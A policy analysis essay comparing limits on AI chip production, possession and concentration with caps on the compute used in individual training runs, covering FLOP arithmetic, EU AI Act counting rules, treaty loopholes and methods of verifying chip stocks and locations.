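# Limits on AI chips versus caps on individual training runs

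## AI chips, training compute and the two kinds of limit

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by performing enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised computer chips. A government that wanted to slow this work, or hold it below some ceiling, could limit how many chips factories make each year, how many a company or country may hold, or how many may sit in one building. It could instead limit how much arithmetic goes into any single model. Both approaches are forms of what policy researchers call compute governance ("compute" means computing power), and both depend on the same physical facts. They differ in what an inspector would have to check and in what a developer would still be free to do.

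States have not agreed to either kind of limit, so there is only indirect evidence about how one would work. It comes from draft treaties, technical studies, US export controls on advanced AI chips since 2022, and older arms-control agreements on other technologies.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of a modern AI model's computation. Nvidia's chips are the most widely used, and their designs descend from graphics chips. Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a countertop microwave, and that Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022. A leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these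 chips.

AI chips appeal to regulators largely because equipment that is so expensive and draws so much power is hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two technical inputs to AI, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and officials can count, and only a few firms in the world can make them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, and that small specialised systems could be dangerous while using very little of it. Limits on chips or on large training runs would not reach those systems.

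Developers use AI chips for training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a chatbot user's question or to carry out the next step of a long task. The same chips can do both, so the number of chips does not show whether a developer is training a model or running one.

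Final training runs also use only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. Epoch AI also estimates that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced released models. A limit on chips would affect all of this activity, while a cap on the size of a training run would directly affect only the runs large enough to reach it.

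### Work, speed and the size of a run

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. Just as a narrow pipe can eventually fill the same tank as a wide one, slower chips can complete the same training run if they run for longer.

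One identity connects the two units, and with them the two kinds of limit:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) and runs at 40% utilisation. It performs 4 × 10^14 operations each second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one such chip roughly 29,000 days, 16 chips about five years, and 100,000 chips about seven hours. The table applies the same assumptions to larger runs.

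| Run size | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 10 months | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2,500 years | 40 years | 5 months |

The smallest run and the smallest group of chips in the table come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests 10^24 FLOP as the largest run that a treaty should allow and 16 H100s as the largest group of chips outside monitored sites. For comparison, it puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The last row is the largest run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, which trained xAI's Grok 4. Developers of closed models now disclose little about their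 training, so larger runs may well have taken place.

These times depend on the number format and on how fully the chips are used. The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and as a rough rule a chip works twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. With 8-bit numbers and the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the 16 chips would need about two years instead of five. The run would still be 10^24 FLOP. Such engineering improvements therefore increase the training possible under a limit on the number of chips, but not under a cap on total operations.

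The identity also shows why the two kinds of limit are not interchangeable. A per-run training cap limits total compute. A developer can use any combination of chips and time that stays within the cap, and can start another run as soon as one ends. For example, the owner of 100,000 chips could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year without exceeding a cap at that level. A hardware limit restricts the number of chips but not how long they run, so in principle any number of chips can reach any total. In practice, long runs are a disadvantage because rivals with more chips move ahead in the meantime, and a five-year run would produce a model with a five-year-old design.

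### How many chips exist

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is not very informative. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

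The unit matters for policy because chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that trend continued under a treaty that fixed the number of chips factories could make each year, the computing power of a year's output would still rise about tenfold in five years. A quota in H100-equivalents would account for this improvement, but it would rely on chip specifications, which predict real performance imperfectly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold.

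Chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Coincidentally, the number of physical chips was also about 20 million.) Perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation by then if installation takes about three months after sale, or 12 million, the approximate total sold by mid-2025, if it takes six. Multiplying that mid-2025 total by Li's 2.6-fold annual growth gives an estimate of around 31 million sold by mid-2026, though this is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's estimates and not a figure it has published.

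All of these numbers have wide margins of error, and most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. The estimates cover the five largest chip designers, which account for the large majority of the total, and do not subtract chips that owners have retired. A treaty capping the world's stock of chips would need a much better baseline.

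Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown in the data, but they are not statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

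The world's stock of AI chips is very large compared with the figures in the table above. At the speed and utilisation of the worked example, twenty million H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about two minutes and match the Grok 4 run in about 17 hours. This is only a comparison of scale, because nobody could join all the world's chips into one machine. Still, it suggests that a determined violator of a training cap would need only a small share of the existing hardware.

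### Four quantities that a limit can count

Hardware stock limits cap the number of chips made per year, the number held, or the number in one facility. They apply whatever the owner uses the chips for. A per-run training cap limits the FLOP used in a single training run.

**Chips made per year.** A production limit restricts the supply of new chips but doesn't reduce the existing stock. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year were new. If governments had then frozen output at the 2025 level, the total would have reached about 33 million a year later and 47 million the year after. Growth would have slowed sharply but not stopped. Even a complete halt in production would leave every existing chip available for training.

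Under a halt in chip production, a leading AI developer could still expand its compute for some years by renting or buying chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommendation systems, smaller AI companies, cloud customers and others used the rest. The number of usable chips would fall only slowly as they aged. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, but developers gave up those chips largely because better ones had arrived. A production halt would remove that reason to retire them.

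**Chips held.** A possession limit caps the chips that a company, a country or the whole world may have. Unlike a production limit, it stops a developer from buying more than the cap allows, but the holder can still decide what to compute and for how long. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It could also use all the chips for one run dozens of times larger than GPT-4's. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

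"Held" also needs a definition. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A ceiling on ownership would therefore barely affect them. To include them, the ceiling would have to apply to the chips a company uses, and someone would have to read the rental contracts to determine that number.

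**Chips in one facility.** The chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together. A concentration limit would take advantage of this by capping the number of chips at any one site, without capping the world's total. Most ordinary commercial uses need far fewer chips in one place than a frontier training run does. Developers could still spread one run across several sites, so the limit's strength depends on how much speed they would lose by doing so. Sastry and colleagues describe a related, smaller-scale mechanism that physically limits the connections between chips.

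A concentration limit would run against the industry's current trend towards larger data centres. The largest AI data centre in August 2024, a Google site, had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. By June 2025, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic had reached the equivalent of 300,000. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months over the period Epoch AI tracks.

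**FLOP in one run.** A per-run training cap is the most targeted of the four and leaves the most hardware in place. Developers could buy as many chips and serve as many users as they liked, and run any number of experiments below the ceiling. That freedom is the main attraction if the purpose is to prevent a model of a certain scale while keeping the benefits of existing ones. It is also the main weakness, because the chips left in civilian use are the ones a government would need for a forbidden run. Breakout time, the time from deciding to break an agreement to having the capability it was meant to prevent, is therefore short.

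Another difficulty with the cap is that an inspector cannot see a run's FLOP total from outside. A visitor can count the chips in a building, but establishing the size of a run requires records, measurements or devices that show how the owner used those chips over days or months.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

No caps on training runs exist, but some laws use the FLOP in a training run to decide which models face extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models it covers. The largest developers of such models must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state.

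These are reporting thresholds. Crossing one brings duties, but neither law forbids a run because of its size. The Grok 4 run was about fifty times the European threshold and five times the Californian one, so a cap at either level would have prohibited it.

Developers must already estimate the FLOP in their large runs to know whether the laws apply, so a cap could build on some existing practice. But a fixed number quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. As compute grows, more and more models exceed a reporting threshold and fall under the rules. A cap that at first affected only the largest developers would eventually constrain the whole industry.

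### The political situation in late 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew during 2026, including within AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported that call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

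President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress have taken little action. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this could change when Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027, though the White House might not welcome any bill.

The most detailed plan from a company head was Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November. It outlined legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The legislation would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before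 a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei calls a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

The waiting period restricts when a developer may use a model for research, so it is neither a limit on hardware stock nor a cap on individual training runs. A company could comply while buying more chips and planning a larger run. A power to block training is closer to a cap, but it would depend on a judgement of risk and need not set a fixed number of FLOP. The plan is also a proposal for American law and would bind only American companies.

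States have agreed on even less with each other. In his earlier essay, Amodei urged the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Those controls restrict hardware, but one government imposes them on another country's companies, and they don't limit what American companies may build. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not restrict either country's chips or training runs.

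## What counts as a controlled chip and what counts as one training run

Both kinds of limit need definitions, and the companies and governments bound by them would look for loopholes. A chip maker can design a product that falls just below the threshold, and a developer can divide one large training run into several small ones. Chip definitions have already been tested this way under US export controls. Developers have had less reason to dispute how training compute is counted, because a high total under the European Union's AI Act brings duties rather than a ban.

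### Which chips to cover

US export controls cover advanced chips based on their total performance, their performance relative to their size, or whether the seller markets them for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) adopt the same criteria in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and note that the US government had already revised them once. The original 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections without reducing the chips' computing speed, and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China until the government dropped the connection test a year later.

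Gaming cards fall close to any threshold for controlled chips. The best of them are within a factor of ten of the H100's speed, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 costs under $2,500. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to the benchmarks.

Training a frontier model on gaming cards would take so many that Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice the attempt. They also warn that if pooling these cards ever worked well, it would cause major problems for verification, and that solving those problems could intrude on private computers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, an analysis of enforcement measures, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) exclude gaming cards and general-purpose processors and leave open whether such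 hardware could be used to break a treaty.

Some accelerators suit inference but lack the operations for backpropagation, the step in training that computes how to adjust each weight. Exempting them would let a country keep serving AI users under a tight hardware limit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the missing operations would stop a determined state from using these chips for training, since it could run those operations on other chips or approximate them. They think it may be impossible to make a chip that is useful for inference and useless for training, and that developing and testing one would take at least two years. The exemption looks safer for ordinary companies, which have fewer resources for evasion and whose employees might report it. But developers also train models on text that other models generate. Generating that text is inference, so an inference-only chip can do it without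 modification.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the US rules use a score called total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 therefore gets about the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. If developers learned to train equally good models with 4-bit numbers, chips built for that format could do far more training than their scores implied.

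A treaty would have to specify how slow a chip must be to be exempt. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, does 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of the H100's speed. If a treaty exempted A100s as obsolete, the owner of 300,000 of them would have the raw arithmetic capacity of 100,000 H100s outside the limit. A treaty would also need a rule for failed chips. An owner at its limit would want to write them off and buy new ones, but some of them might be repairable. The safest rule would count a chip until an inspector had seen it destroyed.

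A processor begins as a die, a bare piece of silicon, which a packaging plant joins to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a treaty counted only finished chips, a country could stockpile dies and memory and assemble them after breaking the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, which would bring dies into the count. Memory performs no arithmetic, so it can't be measured in H100-equivalents and would probably need its own quota.

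### What H100-equivalents leave out

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, considers processing performance, the basis of H100-equivalents, most directly relevant to training and a strong proxy for inference.

A chip's performance depends on memory speed as well as peak arithmetic speed, because the chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Training uses each fetched number many times, so arithmetic speed matters most. Generating text for a single user involves much less reuse, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China to fit under the US limits, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so nearly seven H20s make one H100-equivalent. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and a single H20 can rival an H100 at generating text.

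The conversion also leaves out interconnect, the links through which chips exchange results during training. Ten thousand gaming cards in ten thousand homes might count as a few thousand H100s, but they would train a large model far more slowly than that many H100s in one building.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered memory speed and interconnect as triggers for a pause in AI development. They judged both too complex and variable, and would keep them for secondary checks. That seems reasonable for a threshold aimed at training. But if a ceiling on all chips held also used them only for secondary checks, a country could build up inference capacity that barely counted against its quota.

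### Could phones and home computers replace AI chips?

AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China to slow the development of superintelligence. Its chip rules apply mainly to AI chips, so it matters whether someone could train a frontier model on other hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending the plan, Plan A estimates that this would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world today.

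The estimate assumes an actor motivated enough to solve the technical problems of linking the devices. It also allows for heavy losses, because delays between devices and limited memory make each one much less useful than its raw speed suggests. The essay doesn't give the run size or training time behind the percentage, so this check is rough. If 8 billion phones and computers are in use and the run matches Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP over five months, then 5–10% of the devices, or 400–800 million, would each have to sustain 50–100 billion operations per second. A recent phone can reach about a trillion at its peak, so the estimate would leave room for losses of 90–95%, which is plausible for devices on home and mobile networks.

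Astral Codex Ten concludes that not even the Chinese government could enlist so many devices in secret. That is convincing for frontier-sized runs but less so for runs near a low training cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 run. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would need only about a million devices, and criminals have built networks of hijacked computers at least that large. The engineering is still far behind, since the largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to the essay, and it used AI chips in different places, not phones.

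The estimate will also become outdated. In the essay's forecast, the world's consumer hardware reaches twice its current level in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven economic boom. That is around the point where restrictions on consumer chips would be considered under Plan A.

### What goes into the total for a run

A cap on the total FLOP in a training run counts only the operations between the run's start and end. A developer could stop just below the cap, save a checkpoint, and begin a "new" run from there. A cumulative rule closes this gap by counting all of a model's training across runs.

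The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed legal account of what to count as one model's training. They explain how to count compute towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They treat a model's life as beginning at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), counts as part of the same model.

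| Activity | Plain FLOP total for the latest run | What the Commission's rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from a checkpoint | New operations only | All earlier training of the model |
| Fine-tuning by the original developer | Fine-tuning only | The training of the base model |
| Reinforcement learning on generated data | Weight updates, and perhaps the generation of data | All generation of private data, including discarded attempts |
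| Distillation from a bigger model | The smaller model's training | Generation of private training data, but not the bigger model's training |
| Merging separately trained models | Almost nothing | The training of every model in the merger |
| Experiments before the final run | Nothing | Nothing, if they helped only through lessons that people learned |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Much of the compute can go into making the attempts, which is technically inference, but the Commission counts it towards the training total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count. The compute used to train the grading model does not.

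The compute used to generate publicly accessible data also doesn't count toward a training run's total, since that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A cap would give developers a reason to exploit this exception. A developer could generate an enormous dataset, publish it and then train on it with much less compute counted toward the cap, though its rivals could use the data too.

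Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a bigger one, the teacher. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. This does little harm in a reporting rule, because a very large teacher will usually have crossed the threshold itself. But when a cap took effect, models far above it would already exist. A developer could distil one of them, stay within 10^24 FLOP and keep much of the capability. It could also train several specialist models up to the cap and use them all to teach one student, without counting their compute toward the student's total. Adding the teachers' compute to the student's would prevent this. But the web now contains a great deal of model-written text, so someone would have to decide how much of a model's text a student can train on before that model counts as a teacher.

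Merging combines the weights of separately trained models, for example by averaging them. Averaging takes hardly any compute, so under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, a developer could merge ten models trained with 10^24 FLOP each without any run exceeding the cap. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the merged models, but doesn't say how to count compute they share because they came from the same base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, fine-tunes three copies with 10^23 each and merges them. The total is 9 × 10^23 if the base counts once and 2.1 × 10^24 if it counts three times, so the merged model would fall under a 10^24 cap only if the base counts once.

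Experiments may be the largest omission, since Epoch AI estimates that they used most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into more efficient training. It is unclear whether this exemption applies when an AI agent runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself. Counting all experiments would be hard anyway, because one result may inform dozens of later models.

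The AI Act's rules also apply only to general-purpose models. In the Commission's examples, a chess program or a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A treaty could make the same exception, but an inspector would then have to judge what a half-trained model was for.

### How accurate the count can be

The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate total compute and describes two common methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. The other starts from the model's design. For many language models, the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are essentially the model's weights and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

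The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 9 × 10^23 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^24, which would exceed a 10^24 cap. A cap would need a buffer to cover that error. It would also need room for maintenance, because later updates add to the same cumulative total. After 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, a model under a 10^24 cap would have only 10^23 left for all its updates.

This system counts all operations equally, whatever the length of the numbers. A developer under a cap based on this count would have a reason to use longer numbers, since the extra precision would not add to the total.

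Under the EU system, developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. These rules would suit a cap well, because a government needs such warning if it wants to stop a run.

### Models that another company modifies

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the company changes the model significantly. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes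 more compute for a larger model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. A law firm's commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), suggests that the threshold may be too high. It describes institutions that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it on modest datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute.

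The Commission designed the one-third rule to decide who takes on which duties, and as part of a cap it would be very loose. A third of the Grok 4 run is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 17 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If five companies in a row each increased a model's total training compute by just under a third, and each measured its addition against the model it received, the total would grow about fourfold without any of them reaching the one-third threshold.

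A treaty would do better to drop the fraction and carry over the compute count when a model's weights pass from one company to another. Each developer would then depend on the previous developer's records. This would be hardest to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

### Which boundary is firmer

The boundary is firmer for chips than for training runs, mainly because chips are mass-produced. A laboratory can measure one H100 to determine whether all H100s are controlled, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test years later. Each training run has to be assessed separately, and the finished weights don't show how many operations produced them, so the total depends on the developer's own account of the training history. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, notes that enforcement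 of today's cumulative rules relies on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. A developer could report too low a total by omitting an earlier run or a private dataset, even if every figure it listed was correct.

Chip definitions also become outdated, as the US experience shows. Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the 2022 US rule came out. Scher and Thiergart caution that frontier AI may not always depend on specialised hardware. But a treaty that lowered its threshold to include gaming cards would cover hardware in millions of homes. Chips designed around 4-bit arithmetic or fast memory could also make a quota in H100-equivalents misleading without breaking any rule.

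This weakens the case for chip definitions but does not reverse it. A new chip takes years to develop, and buyers need to know its specifications, so regulators have a good chance of noticing a design that gets around the definition. They could also require manufacturers to submit each design for classification before production. A new training method, by contrast, may involve only a few changes to one company's code, and outsiders might not learn of it until well after the model was finished.

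## Verifying how many chips exist and where they are

Both kinds of limit depend on a reliable count of chips. A limit on hardware means little if nobody knows how much hardware exists. Inspectors can enforce a cap on training runs only on the chips they know about, so a violator could carry out a forbidden run on undeclared chips that inspectors have not found.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten published a taxonomy that sorts the measures in eight treaty proposals by purpose: bringing new chips under control as factories make them, finding chips that already exist, and stopping owners from misusing the chips under control. They expect tracking new chips to remain workable even if a treaty has to cover very small groups of chips, and they expect the search for existing chips to fail first. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and they accept that legal, commercial or sovereignty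 disputes might cause problems sooner.

### Tracking new chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. A fabrication plant, or fab, makes dozens of dies on each silicon wafer. An inspector can calculate how many working dies the fab produced from the number of wafers it processed, the number of dies that fit on each and the fraction that worked. The packaging plant provides a second count, since each model of chip uses a fixed number of dies and memory stacks.

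The weak point is the yield, the fraction of dies that work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 dies each, and 70% of the dies work. If the fab reports a yield of 65%, its records omit 30,000 working dies. Inspectors could narrow the gap by testing samples, watching the destruction of rejects and comparing the fab's figures with the packaging plant's. They would miss a fab they didn't know about, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier chips today because such plants are too large and complex. If a known fab could not be tracked, the regime they describe would halt its production. Only three of the eight proposals call for fab inspections, though six would track production in some way.

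Once chips leave the factory, inspectors can compare a maker's output with its sales, its inventory and the chips it has scrapped. This reveals chips that went missing before the first sale, but not what buyers did with the rest. To find that out, inspectors have to compare sales with installations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates chip smuggling to China, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 gives investigators a place to start, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in storage or in transit.

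A registry would make such comparisons routine. It would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it after any sale, move or failure. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Some of this paperwork exists already. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, the US government adopted rules requiring chip makers to check their customers' identities and to show that those customers do the same for their own customers.

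Inspectors could test a registry by checking a random sample of chips. If they pick 300 registered chips at random and find all of them where they should be, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the registered chips are missing. (As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the sample size.) To be equally confident that fewer than 1,000 chips are missing from a registry of 20 million, they would need a sample of about 60,000, which is a lot of work but possible. The method fails if owners can move chips between visits, and it can't detect chips that nobody registered.

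Chips could also help confirm their own locations. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 km away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away but never closer. With several servers, the typical error can be under 100 km, which is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in but not which building.

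Location checks need no visit and disclose little about a company's operations. But anyone who extracted a chip's key could have another device answer in the chip's place, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. A treaty would therefore have to make a long gap in replies grounds for an inspection. Chips already in use would need new firmware, and some may lack a secure enough place to store a key.

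### Finding existing chips

If every new chip entered the system, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. That search would be difficult because nobody has tracked most existing chips since they left the factory, and a state that expected a treaty could start hiding chips before it signed.

The natural place to start is company records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

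Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which includes only the largest facilities, covers sites with about 15% of the world's chips. Inspectors can count the chips at declared sites. For undeclared sites, six of the eight proposals allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious building at short notice. These inspections depend on good leads, and a state may refuse access to military sites.

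Satellite images can supply some of those leads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts using images with a resolution of 50 cm or better look for a large, flat-roofed hall with an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Repeated images can also show when construction started and whether it matches the owner's announcements. At the two sites in the study, it did not always match. Satellite images don't show the chips, so analysts have to infer their number from the cooling and power equipment. Some of that equipment may be hidden indoors, as substations often are in hot countries.

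The Federation of American Scientists focused on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may well do better. The limit also has a physical basis, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5–10 MW. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each facility size with the training times from the earlier worked example.

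| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

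Satellites could therefore help considerably in verifying a treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, since a site too small for them to detect would need most of a year or longer for a forbidden run. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a site that looks like a supermarket could break the limit in a month. These figures assume that owners make no effort to hide their sites. If a state actively conceals its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

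Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. A data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. At 10 MW, there are few enough customers with this pattern to check individually. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Investigators would also have to check cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States, and factories that run around the clock. A 0.1 MW site would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators would need the local utility's help, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records.

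Even if instruments miss a secret data centre, the builders, technicians and suppliers it needs might reveal it. A UN (2025) advisory board's brief on verifying frontier AI lists whistleblower protections as one method, so that employees can credibly vouch for their employers' claims. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources or intercept communications. But small sites employ fewer people, and a tip-off may arrive long after a training run has finished. Whistleblower protections are also less useful to employees whose own government runs the secret site.

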